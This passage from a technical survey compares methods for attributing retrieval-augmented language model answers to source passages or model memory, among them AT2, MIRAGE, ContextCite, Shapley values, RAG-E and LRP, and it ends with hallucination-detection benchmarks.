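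Attention weights are a by-product of the forward pass. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, known as heads, and the simplest method averages the weights over all of them. According to Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, this average works well for some models and badly for others, because heads do different jobs. Their method, AT2, learns how much to trust each head:

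$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i).$$

Here $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention from the answer tokens to passage $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the learned coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random parts of the prompt and adjusts $\theta$ until the scores predict how the removals change the answer's probability.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which took about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes. Once trained, it scored an answer from Llama 3.1 8B in less than half the time of one forward pass. They tested it on that model and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three question-answering datasets. AT2 did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, and better than either average attention or a simple gradient method. Coefficients learned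 from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

AT2's coefficients are trained for one model, so replacing the generator means training them again. They are also the same for every prompt. A head with a high coefficient can attend strongly to a passage whose value vector contributes little to a particular answer, and AT2 cannot account for this. LRP also traces relevance through the value vectors and the later layers.

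### MIRAGE

MIRAGE, the method of Qi and colleagues, first looks for answer tokens that depend on the passages. For each token it compares the model's predictions with and without them:

$$m_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\,i}_{\text{with}} \,\|\, P^{\,i}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Without labelled examples to set a better threshold, MIRAGE keeps the tokens whose score is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average, so whether it keeps a token depends on the other scores in the same answer.

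For every token it keeps, MIRAGE finds the token that would have been most probable without the passages. If that token were "1975" in the Sydney example, the target would be the probability of "1973" minus the probability of "1975". MIRAGE then takes the gradient of this difference with respect to each passage token, uses the gradient's length as the score, and cites the passages that contain the highest-scoring tokens. The auditor doesn't have to choose a rival token, as they would with contrastive LRP. But a length can't be negative, so the scores don't show which passages counted against the answer.

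Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 short answers in five languages from the XOR-AttriQA set. A small multilingual model, mT5-base, generated the answers. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators in 83.4% of cases, or 86.7% after they tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% when they translated everything into English and 68.0% without translation.

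On ELI5, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 45.6 with Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own citations. The gap was much smaller with Llama 2 (27.6 against 26.0), and MIRAGE's precision was much lower than that of Llama 2's own citations (26.2 against 37.9).

These figures measure support, since the annotators and the entailment model judged whether a passage backs up the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad prevents false alarms, while a passage said that entering the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the passage doesn't support the claim. If the goal is to find what influenced the answer, this looks more like a miss, because the passage mentions both the code and the keypad.

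### Removing passages one at a time or in combinations

AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation. Some of the computation can be saved without approximation, because in a model that processes text from left to right, removing passage 6 doesn't change the internal values for passages 1 to 5. Software can reuse those values, which roughly halves the computation spent on passages when there are ten of equal length.

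ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also removes one piece of text at a time, usually a sentence. It then measures how far the whole output distribution moves, summed over the answer tokens $r_j$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(c_i) = \sum_j \mathrm{JSD}\big(P(r_j \mid C, Q)\,\|\,P(r_j \mid C \setminus c_i, Q)\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In the formula, $C$ is the full context, $c_i$ is the removed sentence and $Q$ is the question. A sentence scores highly if removing it changes the predictions in any direction, so evidence for "1932" can score as highly as evidence for "1973".

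ContextCite removes random combinations of sources, typically keeping each source with probability one half. It records the probability $p$ of the original answer for each combination, then fits a linear model to $\log(p/(1-p))$. Each source's score is its coefficient in that model.

Shapley values also use combinations, but average a passage's effect over all of them:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

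where $D$ is the set of passages and $v(S)$ is the log-probability of the answer when the prompt has only the passages in $S$. Two copies of a fact share the credit under this rule, while leave-one-out may give neither any. Exact values for ten passages need all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample by fitting a weighted linear model, so it differs from ContextCite mainly in how it samples and weights the subsets.

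In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with ten passages, five of them relevant. For each question, they tested every set of three passages to find the one whose removal most lowered the answer's log-probability, then checked how many of those three each method had ranked in its top three. A random choice would find 30% of them on average.

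| Method | Passage subsets | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ContextCite | 100 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ContextCite | 32 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

A sample of 100 subsets was about as good as the full 1,024. Leave-one-out did much worse, scoring only about 0.6 at identifying the five most important passages, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

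Li and colleagues found the reverse. They measured how accurately ARC-JSD and ContextCite picked out the relevant sentence, giving ContextCite 256 model calls per answer. These are the results for the two larger of their four models.

| Dataset | Average sentences | Qwen2 7B: ContextCite / ARC-JSD | Gemma 2 9B: ContextCite / ARC-JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 75.1% / 80.0% | 76.4% / 81.8% |
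| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 68.4% / 82.3% | 70.4% / 79.4% |
| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 60.3% / 76.8% | 60.9% / 78.2% |

Two differences in setup help reconcile the studies. A hundred subsets are plenty for fitting a linear model with 10 coefficients, but 256 are few for one with 94. Consistent with this, ARC-JSD's lead was smallest on the shortest texts. Li and colleagues also looked only for the single best sentence, whereas Nematov and colleagues looked for a group, which puts any method that never removes two passages together at a disadvantage.

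In a third comparison, which method scored better depended on the model. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, removed each method's top-ranked segment on HotpotQA and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. With Qwen3 8B, the fall was 92.2 for AttriBoT and 45.2 for ContextCite, but with Llama 3 8B it was 23.3 for AttriBoT and 41.7 for ContextCite. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this test if the segments and the target are the same, because leave-one-out picks the segment whose removal causes the largest fall. AttriBoT's lower score on Llama therefore has to come from its approximations or from a difference in set-up.

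### What each method costs

The table assumes a prompt with 10 passages and a 50-token answer that the model has already written. One forward pass scores the whole answer, each passage counts as one source, and no pass reuses computation from another.

| Method | Access | Forward passes | Backward passes | What raises the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own citations | Text | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
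| Average attention | Attention weights | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| AT2 | Attention weights | 1, after about 64,000 for training | 0 | A new model |
| LRP, one answer token | Full model | 1 | 1 | Explained tokens |
| LRP, every answer token | Full model | 1 | 50 | Explained tokens |
| MIRAGE | Full model | 2 | About 8 | Context-sensitive tokens |
| Leave-one-out | Answer probabilities | 11, less work with AttriBoT | 0 | Passages |
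| ARC-JSD | Full output distributions | 11 | 0 | Passages or sentences |
| ContextCite | Answer probabilities | 32 to 256 | 0 | Chosen sample size |
| Approximate Shapley | Answer probabilities | 100 | 0 | Ten per passage |
| Exact Shapley | Answer probabilities | 1,024 | 0 | Doubles with each passage |

The figure for MIRAGE assumes token scores follow a bell curve, which puts about 16% of them above the threshold. Longer prompts slow every pass, whichever method the auditor uses.

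If a backward pass takes as long as two to four forward passes, running LRP separately on all 50 tokens takes as long as 100 to 200 forward passes. That is similar to ContextCite and far more than leave-one-out. Checkpointing adds another forward pass per token. But explaining "1973" alone takes only one forward and one backward pass, as does explaining the whole answer at once with the summed logits as the target.

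A removal method also gives more than one score per passage, because each forward pass gives the probability of every answer token. Leave-one-out can therefore score 10 passages against each of 50 answer tokens in 11 passes. LRP needs 50 backward passes for the same answer, but these score every prompt token against every answer token. Leave-one-out would need a forward pass per prompt token to do that. Removal therefore takes little compute when judging a few passages, but LRP is more efficient for finding the words inside them.

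### Auditing the retriever and the generator together

All of these methods start after retrieval has finished. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti et al., 2026) covers both the retriever and the generator. Its framework, RAG-E, explains why the retriever ranked a passage highly, measures how much the generator used it, and compares the two.

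For the retriever, RAG-E uses integrated gradients. The retriever's score $s$ is the dot product of a question vector and a passage vector. Token $i$ of the text, with embedding $\phi_i$, receives

$$\beta_i = (\phi_i - \phi_i^0) \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi_i},$$

where the gradients come from $L = 100$ points on a straight line between a neutral text and the real one. The neutral text matters. Replacing ordinary tokens with the token for unknown words gave more faithful scores than the padding token that the original integrated-gradients paper recommends. On a perturbation test where a random ranking scores about 0, the two baselines scored 0.50 and 0.41 for a retriever named DRAGON, and 0.73 and 0.67 for another, Arctic Embed 2.

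The explanations suggest that both retrievers rely heavily on matching keywords, although their designers built them to compare meanings. Nouns and names made up over 70% of the highest-scoring words for Arctic Embed 2 and about half for DRAGON. When Randl and colleagues asked who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time", Arctic Embed 2 focused on "ancient time" and returned passages about the pharaohs Amenhotep II and Thutmose III.

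RAG-E uses approximate Shapley values for the generator. Randl and colleagues argue that methods based on a model's internals are better in principle, because their results depend directly on how the model works. They chose a black-box method anyway because language models' architectures vary more and more, and because a prompt usually has few enough passages that removing them takes a manageable amount of computation. These reasons are practical, and they report no test in which LRP failed. The concern about architectures is fair, given how much LRP's results on Mixtral depended on having a rule for the router.

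For ten passages, the framework samples 100 subsets in complementary pairs, so that each passage is in exactly one subset of every pair. It then fits Kernel SHAP to many random parts of this sample and averages the fits, which brought the estimates closer to exact Shapley values without more model calls.

RAG-E's alignment score, WARG, first decides which passages the generator used. A passage counts as used if its share of the positive attribution is more than 1.5 times an equal share, which for ten passages means more than 15%. If the generator used $h$ passages, then

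$$\mathrm{WARG} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{used}} - \bar r_{\text{unused}}}{\bar r_{\text{top } h} - \bar r_{\text{rest}}},$$

where each $\bar r$ is the average retriever score of a group of passages. Suppose four passages have retriever scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the generator used only the second. The numerator is 3 − 7/3 = 0.67, the denominator is 4 − 2 = 2, and WARG is 0.33. It would be 1 if the generator had used only the first passage and −1 if it had used only the last.

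Randl and colleagues tested both retrievers with three generators on 100 to 200 questions from each of three sets. The table shows how often the retriever's top passage was not among the three passages the generator used most. Each range spans the results for the two retrievers.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 76.5–77.5% | 72.0–74.5% | 40.5–41.5% |
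| TREC CAsT | 34.0–40.0% | 32.0–35.0% | 45.0–47.0% |
| QAMPARI | 23.0–28.0% | 16.0–21.0% | 38.0–41.0% |

In the reverse failure, the generator relied most on a passage outside the retriever's top three. This happened in 15% to 83% of queries, even though the prompt described the passages as ordered from most to least relevant.

If the two rankings were unrelated, the retriever's first choice would fall outside the generator's top three 70% of the time. Llama and Qwen were slightly worse than chance on PopQA, but this may be due more to the passages than to the models. For a question about the film *May*, all ten passages came from the film's Wikipedia page, several of them from its list of references, and the order of such fragments means little. A generator that skips the first passage and uses the fourth may also be correcting the retriever. Removal-based scores are also low for facts that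 the model already knows.

WARG separated well-ordered prompts from badly ordered ones by a wider margin than ordinary correlations did. With DRAGON and Llama on PopQA, it averaged 0.74 when retrieved passages came first and −0.34 when random ones did, compared with 0.50 and −0.26 for Spearman's rank correlation. The margin is wider partly because WARG divides by the best achievable difference, which stretches the scale. High WARG scores were also more common among correct answers, but Randl and colleagues show a wrong answer that scored a perfect 1.

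Randl and colleagues also report a large advantage over other methods on the generator. On MS MARCO questions with five passages, their method scored 0.72 for faithfulness, ContextCite 0.38 and MIRAGE 0.25. The comparison favors their method because the test required a score for each answer token, and they spread ContextCite's and MIRAGE's scores evenly over the answer, although MIRAGE does attribute individual tokens. LIME, an older method that, much like ContextCite, fits a linear model to the effects of randomly removing parts of the input, also scored 0.72 when it had a separate target for each token. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from the choice of target. The three methods took similar amounts of time, 28 to 32 seconds per question, including writing the answer.

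### Where LRP stands in these comparisons

Qi, Cohen-Wang, Li, Nematov, Randl, Trinh and their respective colleagues did not include LRP in their evaluations, so their results don't show whether it traces retrieved passages better or worse than MIRAGE, AT2, ContextCite, AttriBoT, ARC-JSD or Shapley values. The closest result on a retrieval-style task comes from a small HotpotQA trial by Liang and colleagues, in which AttnLRP had mixed results.

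AttnLRP did better than a plain gradient on Qwen3's errors, so it is a promising replacement for the gradient in MIRAGE, which Qi and colleagues designed to accept other attribution methods. The public MIRAGE demo already uses AttnLRP, but the scores Qi and colleagues published are for the gradient.

Adding LRP to the existing tests wouldn't show whether it traces sources better than other methods, because most of these tests score a method by what happens when text is removed. As Trinh and colleagues point out, such tests favour methods that work by removing text. A fair comparison would also remove several pieces of text at once, change facts in the text, and give every method the same target to explain.

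### Which method to use when

An auditor can't run LRP, MIRAGE or AT2 on a closed model. ContextCite and Shapley values need the probability of a fixed answer under a changed prompt, and ARC-JSD needs the whole distribution, so none of them work if the interface returns only text. In that case, the auditor can still use the model's citations, or remove passages, rerun the model and compare the new answers with the old. If the model samples its words at random, both the original and the changed prompts need several runs. Feeding the answer to an open model and explaining that model instead is unsafe because, as Qi and colleagues warn, a model that wouldn't naturally have written the answer may not give a valid attribution for it.

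When the model is open and there are up to about ten passages, removing passages should come first. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so exact Shapley values are practical to compute, and about 100 subsets are enough to estimate them for ten passages. LRP is then useful for finding which words in the top passage mattered.

Long prompts reverse that order, because leave-one-out on 100 passages takes 101 passes over a very long text, and a linear model needs more subsets as the number of sources grows. LRP still takes one backward pass per explained token, if the intermediate values fit in memory. AT2 avoids the backward pass and suits a system that produces thousands of answers with the same model. Compared with leave-one-out on ten passages, it saves enough computation to offset its training after roughly 6,000 answers. Either LRP or AT2 can produce a shortlist of passages, which the auditor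 then removes one at a time and in groups.

LRP is the natural choice for detail below the level of a layer. Li and colleagues used ARC-JSD to find the attention heads and feed-forward layers that mattered most, but they note that the method doesn't identify individual neurons. LRP assigns every neuron a share of relevance in the same pass that scores the passages. An auditor can look up which neurons had the most relevance for "1973", switch them off and see whether the year in the answer changes.

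## Tracing an answer to the passages or to the model's memory

An auditor can't determine from relevance scores over the prompt whether a fact came from a passage or from parametric memory, because LRP assigns no relevance to learned weights. Suppose a toy model computes the logit of "1973" from two neurons, each with an input of 2 and a weight of 3. The copying neuron passes on whatever year the passage gives, and its input comes from "1973" in passage 1. The recall neuron learned the opening date in training, and its input comes from the words "Opera House". Each neuron adds 6 to the logit, so LRP assigns 6 to "1973" and 6 to "Opera House". If the recall neuron's input comes from "Opera House" in passage 1 rather than in the question, passage 1 receives all 12, even though half the logit came from memory.

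Looking at which words received the relevance helps a little. High relevance on the year suggests that the model copied it. High relevance on the name is ambiguous, because the model may have used the name to recall the date or to find the right passage. AttnLRP gives relevance to the queries and keys that match a question to a passage, so the name would receive high relevance in both cases.

The two neurons are easier to tell apart than the words. If passage 1 gave 1985 instead, the copying neuron would raise the logit of "1985", while the recall neuron would still raise that of "1973". An auditor who knew what each neuron does could see that each supplied half the score. LRP already calculates these shares, but nobody has labelled the components of a real model.

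### Sorting heads by their relevance

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) tried to label attention heads by comparing their relevance when an answer comes from the context with their relevance when it comes from the model's memory. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B-it.

To make the models answer from the passage, they used NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 questions whose passages contain a false answer in place of the true one. For example, a passage might say that Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter. They explained the logit of the false answer, which the model is unlikely to have learned in training. To make the models answer from memory, they asked questions without any passage (the closed-book setting) and explained the correct answer when the model gave it.

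Head $h$ produces a vector $z_i^h$ at every token position $i$. Its score for an answer $y$ is the sum of the positive relevance over all positions and all entries $k$ of the vector:

$$R^h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\big(R(z_{i,k}^h \mid y),\, 0\big).$$

The next step subtracts the closed-book average from the average with counterfactual passages:

$$D_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{passage}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{closed-book}}\big[R^h(y_{\text{true}})\big].$$

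The 100 heads with the highest $D_h$ are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. Llama and Mistral have 1,024 heads each and Gemma has 672, so each group makes up about 10% to 15% of a model's heads. Here is how the score works for three made-up heads:

| Head | Relevance with a false passage | Relevance without passages | $D_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 |
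| B | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Head A looks like an in-context head and head B like a parametric one. Head C matters most in both settings but falls into neither group, because the score measures specialisation rather than importance. The procedure also selects heads by rank, so it would find 100 of each kind in any model, even one whose heads don't specialise in this way.

Kahardipraja and colleagues report that keeping only positive relevance separates the groups more clearly. However, this hides heads that lower the target logit. Because the target is a single logit, the method also misses heads that help the false answer by lowering the true answer's logit. A contrastive target with signed relevance could reveal both kinds of heads.

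### Removing the heads

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by setting the heads' activations to zero and measuring recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. Before they zeroed any heads, Llama's recall on NQ-Swap was 87.67% with the original passages, 68.73% with the false ones and 51.64% without passages.

Removing 20 in-context heads when the prompt had a passage, or 20 parametric heads when it had none, lowered Llama's recall by between 13.86% and 63.84%, depending on the setting. Removing 100 heads lowered it by between 44.26% and 68.66%. Removing random heads hardly changed the answers. Recall also dropped on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, although the heads were chosen using scores from NQ-Swap alone. Mistral and Gemma showed similar trends.

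An older way to find such heads uses only attention weights. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) recounts that researchers first identified "retrieval heads", a small set of heads that copy from the prompt, using the needle-in-a-haystack test. This test hides a piece of information in a long text and checks whether the model can find it. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by attention.

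The comparison favours relevance, but it isn't a clean test of which method better identifies copying, because removing any set of heads that the model needs to understand a question also lowers recall. The comparison also used only the older kind of attention-based selection. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* describes an improved method from 2025, QRHead, which scores heads by how they attend in response to the query on realistic tasks.

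Removing in-context heads also lowered recall in the closed-book setting, where there was no passage to read. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that these heads also process the question. An auditor therefore can't treat high relevance in them as proof that an answer came from a passage. The parametric heads separated the two settings better, since removing them had little effect when the prompt had a passage. Removing them even slightly improved recall with false passages, perhaps because the model then relied more on the text.

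The set-up was simpler than most RAG systems. When Kahardipraja and colleagues used a real retriever, they put only its top passage in the prompt, and in those removal tests they kept only answers whose words all appeared in the passage. So the results don't show how the heads behave when the prompt contains ten passages. The analysis also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which may store much of the model's factual knowledge, and Kahardipraja and colleagues list how the heads interact with these layers as an open question.

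### Heads that read the question and heads that copy

The closed-book result led Kahardipraja and colleagues to look for different jobs among the in-context heads. For this they used the relevance of the attention weights. If $A_{i,j}^h$ is the weight with which position $i$ attends to token $j$, then token $j$'s score in head $h$ is

$$\rho_j^h = \sum_i \max\big(R(A_{i,j}^h \mid y),\, 0\big).$$

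Summing $\rho_j^h$ over the question's tokens ranks the heads that read the question, called task heads. Summing it over the answer's tokens in the passage ranks the retrieval heads. CP-LRP can't produce either ranking because it assigns no relevance to the attention weights.

In Llama, relevance on the question peaked in the middle layers, and relevance on the answer peaked in later ones. All three models had in-context heads in the middle layers and parametric heads before and after them. The paper suggests that the early parametric heads add facts from the model's memory to the prompt's vectors before the in-context heads use them. If so, information from memory and from the passage is already mixed by the middle of the network.

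They tested the labels by copying head outputs from one prompt to another, using biographies of 4,255 people from Wikidata. They recorded the task heads' outputs for a question such as "At which date was he born?" and inserted them while the model processed another person's biography without a question. The model usually answered the missing question. Averaged over the three models, recall was 78.75 percentage points higher than with random heads.

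Transplanting the outputs of the parametric heads carried facts from one person to another. When the outputs came from an unfinished sentence about John Steinbeck's job, Mistral answered that Paul McCartney was born in Salinas, California, Steinbeck's birthplace. The average gain over random heads was 30.41 points. Forcing the retrieval heads to attend to poem titles hidden in the biographies raised recall of the titles by 83.15 points.

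These interventions doubled or tripled the task heads' outputs and multiplied attention scores on the poem titles by 1,000. The experiments therefore show what the heads can do when strongly amplified, which is weaker evidence of what they do in an ordinary answer.

### A probe for the source of a token

Kahardipraja and colleagues then used the retrieval heads to build a detector for the source of an answer's first token. They describe the results as preliminary. The detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values. It first measures how strongly each retrieval head pushes the model toward a candidate token $t$:

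$$L_h(t) = \mathrm{LN}\big(W_O^h z^h\big) \cdot W_U[t].$$

Here $z^h$ is the head's output at the last position, $W_O^h$ converts it to the size of the model's main vectors, LN is layer normalisation and $W_U[t]$ holds the weights that produce the logit of $t$. The probe takes a weighted sum of these scores, $\sum_h w_h L_h(t)$, with learned weights $w_h$, and labels the token as coming from the passage if the total exceeds a threshold.

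The training data came from NQ-Swap with false passages and included only cases in which the passage's answer and the remembered answer were both among the model's ten most likely next tokens. This made it possible to compare the two sources on identical prompts.

The table shows the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen passage token above a randomly chosen memory token. Guessing would give 50%. The other columns show how often two methods picked the exact position of the answer in the passage. One method uses the retrieval heads' attention, weighted by the probe, and the other uses an ordinary AttnLRP map of the prompt.

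| Model | Probe AUC | Position found by attention | Position found by AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 84% | 96% |

AttnLRP found the position most often on every model, but it needs a backward pass, while the probe uses values from the forward pass. Averaging the heads' attention without the learned weights gave results about 10% lower.

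The AUC is less impressive than it looks, because searching the passage for the candidate token would probably separate most of the cases too. The false answer appears in the passage and the true one usually doesn't. That search fails when the passage states a fact that the model also remembers, so this is when an auditor needs the probe, but the probe was neither trained nor tested on such cases. The position results are also limited, because the test used only answers that came from the passage. AttnLRP's scores of 96% to 99% show that it can find a copied word, but not that it can tell whether the model copied the answer.

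### When the model already knows what the passage says

Trinh and colleagues studied this overlap in July 2026, using attribution scores for pieces of the prompt instead of values from inside the model. Researchers usually can't know what a model learned in training, so the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on a collection of cybersecurity texts and compared each model before and after fine-tuning.

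The WMDP-Cyber++ dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each comes with six segments of text, three from the fine-tuning collection and three from a related collection excluded from fine-tuning. GPT-4o rated the segments for relevance and smoothed them into one document. The study tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TokenShapley and TracLLM, but no LRP variant.

Fine-tuning changed the rankings considerably. The overlap between rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a measure that gives most weight to the top places and equals 1 when rankings are identical. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which measure changes in the answer's probability, generally fell once the model had learned the material. Scores from TokenShapley, which relies on the model's internal vectors, changed only slightly.

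When an auditor removes a segment to test its effect, the model may still produce the same answer from information in its weights, which the auditor can't remove. A low score can therefore mean that the segment is irrelevant or that the weights already contain its content.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores show which segments the model had learned. They used each method as a classifier, roughly by labelling low-scoring segments as known from training and high-scoring ones as new. They included only questions that the model could answer without the text after fine-tuning but not before. Accuracy was close to 0.5, and the highest was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, the AUC was also about 0.5 for every method.

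That result shows that these scores don't indicate whether the training data contained a segment. It is weaker evidence about whether a method can detect use of the prompt, because a model may take a fact from the prompt even when it also learned that fact in training. In that case, a high score for a learned segment is correct, but the classifier counts it as an error. The classifier also mislabels a new segment that the model didn't use, because it treats the low score as a sign of prior knowledge.

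Researchers also disagree about what the score should measure. Trinh and colleagues want a segment that helps to answer the question correctly to score highly even if the model has learned its content. Such a score would measure something closer to support than to influence. If a model answers entirely from memory, a score near zero correctly measures the passage's influence, and it is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer.

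The two studies are compatible because they tested different cases. Kahardipraja and colleagues separated tokens when passage and memory disagreed, while Trinh and colleagues tried to separate segments when passage and memory overlapped. LRP might handle overlap better than removal does, because it follows the computation that took place and having the same information in memory doesn't automatically reduce a passage's share of the relevance. But the toy model shows how memory can also inflate that share, and neither study tested LRP on overlapping knowledge.

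### How well relevance ranks components

Any method of tracing sources through heads depends on whether relevance picks out components that matter. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, included AttnLRP as a baseline on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB). MIB tests a ranking by keeping the top $k$ components and replacing the outputs of all others with values from an altered prompt. If $L_k$ is the resulting gap between the logits of the answers to the original and altered prompts, then

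$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{L_k - L_0}{L_{\text{all}} - L_0}.$$

A value of 1 means the chosen components reproduce the full gap. The benchmark averages this value over different values of $k$ and covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out which person in a sentence receives an object.

Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking of components. At each training step, it picks a random $k$, partly replaces the components outside its current top $k$, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It scored significantly higher than every baseline Arora and colleagues tested, including AttnLRP, partly because it trains on nearly the same objective that the test measures. Arora and colleagues regard this overlap as a strength.

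AttnLRP still performed reasonably well, ranking components similarly to Matryoshka Attribution and to direct interventions, which replace one component at a time. The weaker gradient methods' rankings differed from Matryoshka Attribution's mainly for feed-forward blocks, and much less for attention heads. A simpler gradient method might therefore have selected many of the same heads as AttnLRP in the study of in-context heads. AttnLRP also has a practical advantage for audits because it explains a single answer in one backward pass, whereas Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking for a whole dataset.

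*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides more indirect evidence. Its method, LTP, sends the weights that produce the target's logit backward through the model. LTP treats the softmax as AttnLRP does and lets the user choose how to divide the signal at each product. By default, half goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, with an even split in gated layers. The main comparison omits AttnLRP, but AttnLRP's rules give the same proportions, so LTP's results are probably also some evidence about AttnLRP.

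One test removed or kept the components that each method ranked highest. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to complete factual statements from memory, LTP's ranking of heads and neurons scored 123.5. The next best method, which ranked heads by the size of their activations, scored 92.8. This simpler method scored higher than LTP, 92.9 to 86.9, when the task was to identify who receives an object.

The best division of the signal was different for ranking prompt tokens than for ranking model components. On the factual statements, token rankings were best when 50% to 70% of the signal went through the values and their counterparts in the gated layers. Component rankings were best when about 20% went that way and the other 80% went through queries, keys and gates. That makes AttnLRP a safer choice than CP-LRP for studying heads.

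Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from a different prompt and measures the change. They scored all 1,024 heads on 200 examples of the object task. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 heads appeared in both top 20s. Among the heads with a real effect, the rankings correlated at 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Across all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. An auditor can therefore put some trust in the top of such a ranking but not in the order further down, and a fixed cut-off of 100 heads may include some whose rank is largely noise.

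### What ablating a head can show

Setting a head's output to zero while leaving everything else in place shows whether the model depended on that output, but not what the output contained. If removing a head changes the answer from "1973" to a wrong year, the head may have carried the date from passage 1, or it may have carried the information that the user was asking for a date. The drop in closed-book recall after removing in-context heads is ambiguous in the same way.

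A head that carried the date can also appear unnecessary when it is removed, because other heads may do the same job or later layers may make up for the loss. Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account would require testing every combination of components, which takes $2^n$ forward passes for $n$ components. This is impossible with 1,024 heads, so researchers test single heads or groups chosen in advance.

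Zeroing a head, like zeroing a token, can also disrupt the model just because the zeroed value is unusual, so Jantsch and colleagues added the comparison with patching.

Patching can test whether a particular retrieval head carries the year from the passage. An auditor could change the date in passage 1 to 1985, record the head's output, and insert it into the original run at the same position. If the model now answers "1985", the head carries the year, and its signal is strong enough to override the model's memory. If the answer stays "1973", the head may not carry the year, or other heads and the model's memory may outweigh it.

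Even a successful patch doesn't prove that the original answer depended on the passage alone. In the toy model, the passage and memory each contributed 6 to the logit of "1973". If a logit of 5 were enough to beat every rival year, either source would have produced the answer without the other, so attributing it to only one would be wrong.

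## Detecting unsupported answers from relevance patterns

Detecting unsupported answers is easier than tracing where a fact came from. A detector only has to predict whether an answer contains a claim that the passages don't support, so it can use any pattern that tends to accompany such claims, even one that doesn't faithfully explain the computation. Hu and colleagues looked for such a pattern in relevance with their method, LRP4RAG. They expected the retrieved text to receive less relevance for answers with unsupported claims than for supported answers.

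### What the labels mean

Most of the tests use RAGTruth, a set of question-answering responses, news summaries and texts written from data in which human annotators marked the unsupported spans. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, know of no other public RAG benchmark with human labels fine enough to test individual tokens. LRP4RAG's tests use 989 answers each from Llama-7B and Llama-13B. The question-answering part of RAGTruth has 5,934 answers, which is six times 989, so LRP4RAG's answers are presumably two models' responses to the same questions from that part.

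RAGTruth's annotators judged whether the retrieved passages supported an answer, not whether it was true. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reprints an answer that explains how to make sesame milk by grinding the seeds and adding water. The passages mention homemade sesame milk but give no method, so the annotator marked the explanation as unsupported while noting that it might be correct.

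The second dataset, Dolly-15k, is a general collection of instructions with reference answers. Hu and colleagues selected 2,000 samples with a short context, had Qwen2.5 models answer them, and asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with the reference. The resulting labels are therefore closer to measuring correctness than support from the context. In one sample, the instruction asked what the Mauritius fody looks like, and the model replied that it is a rare, endangered bird found only on Mauritius. The context supports all of this, but the reply doesn't answer the question, and the dataset counts it as a hallucination.

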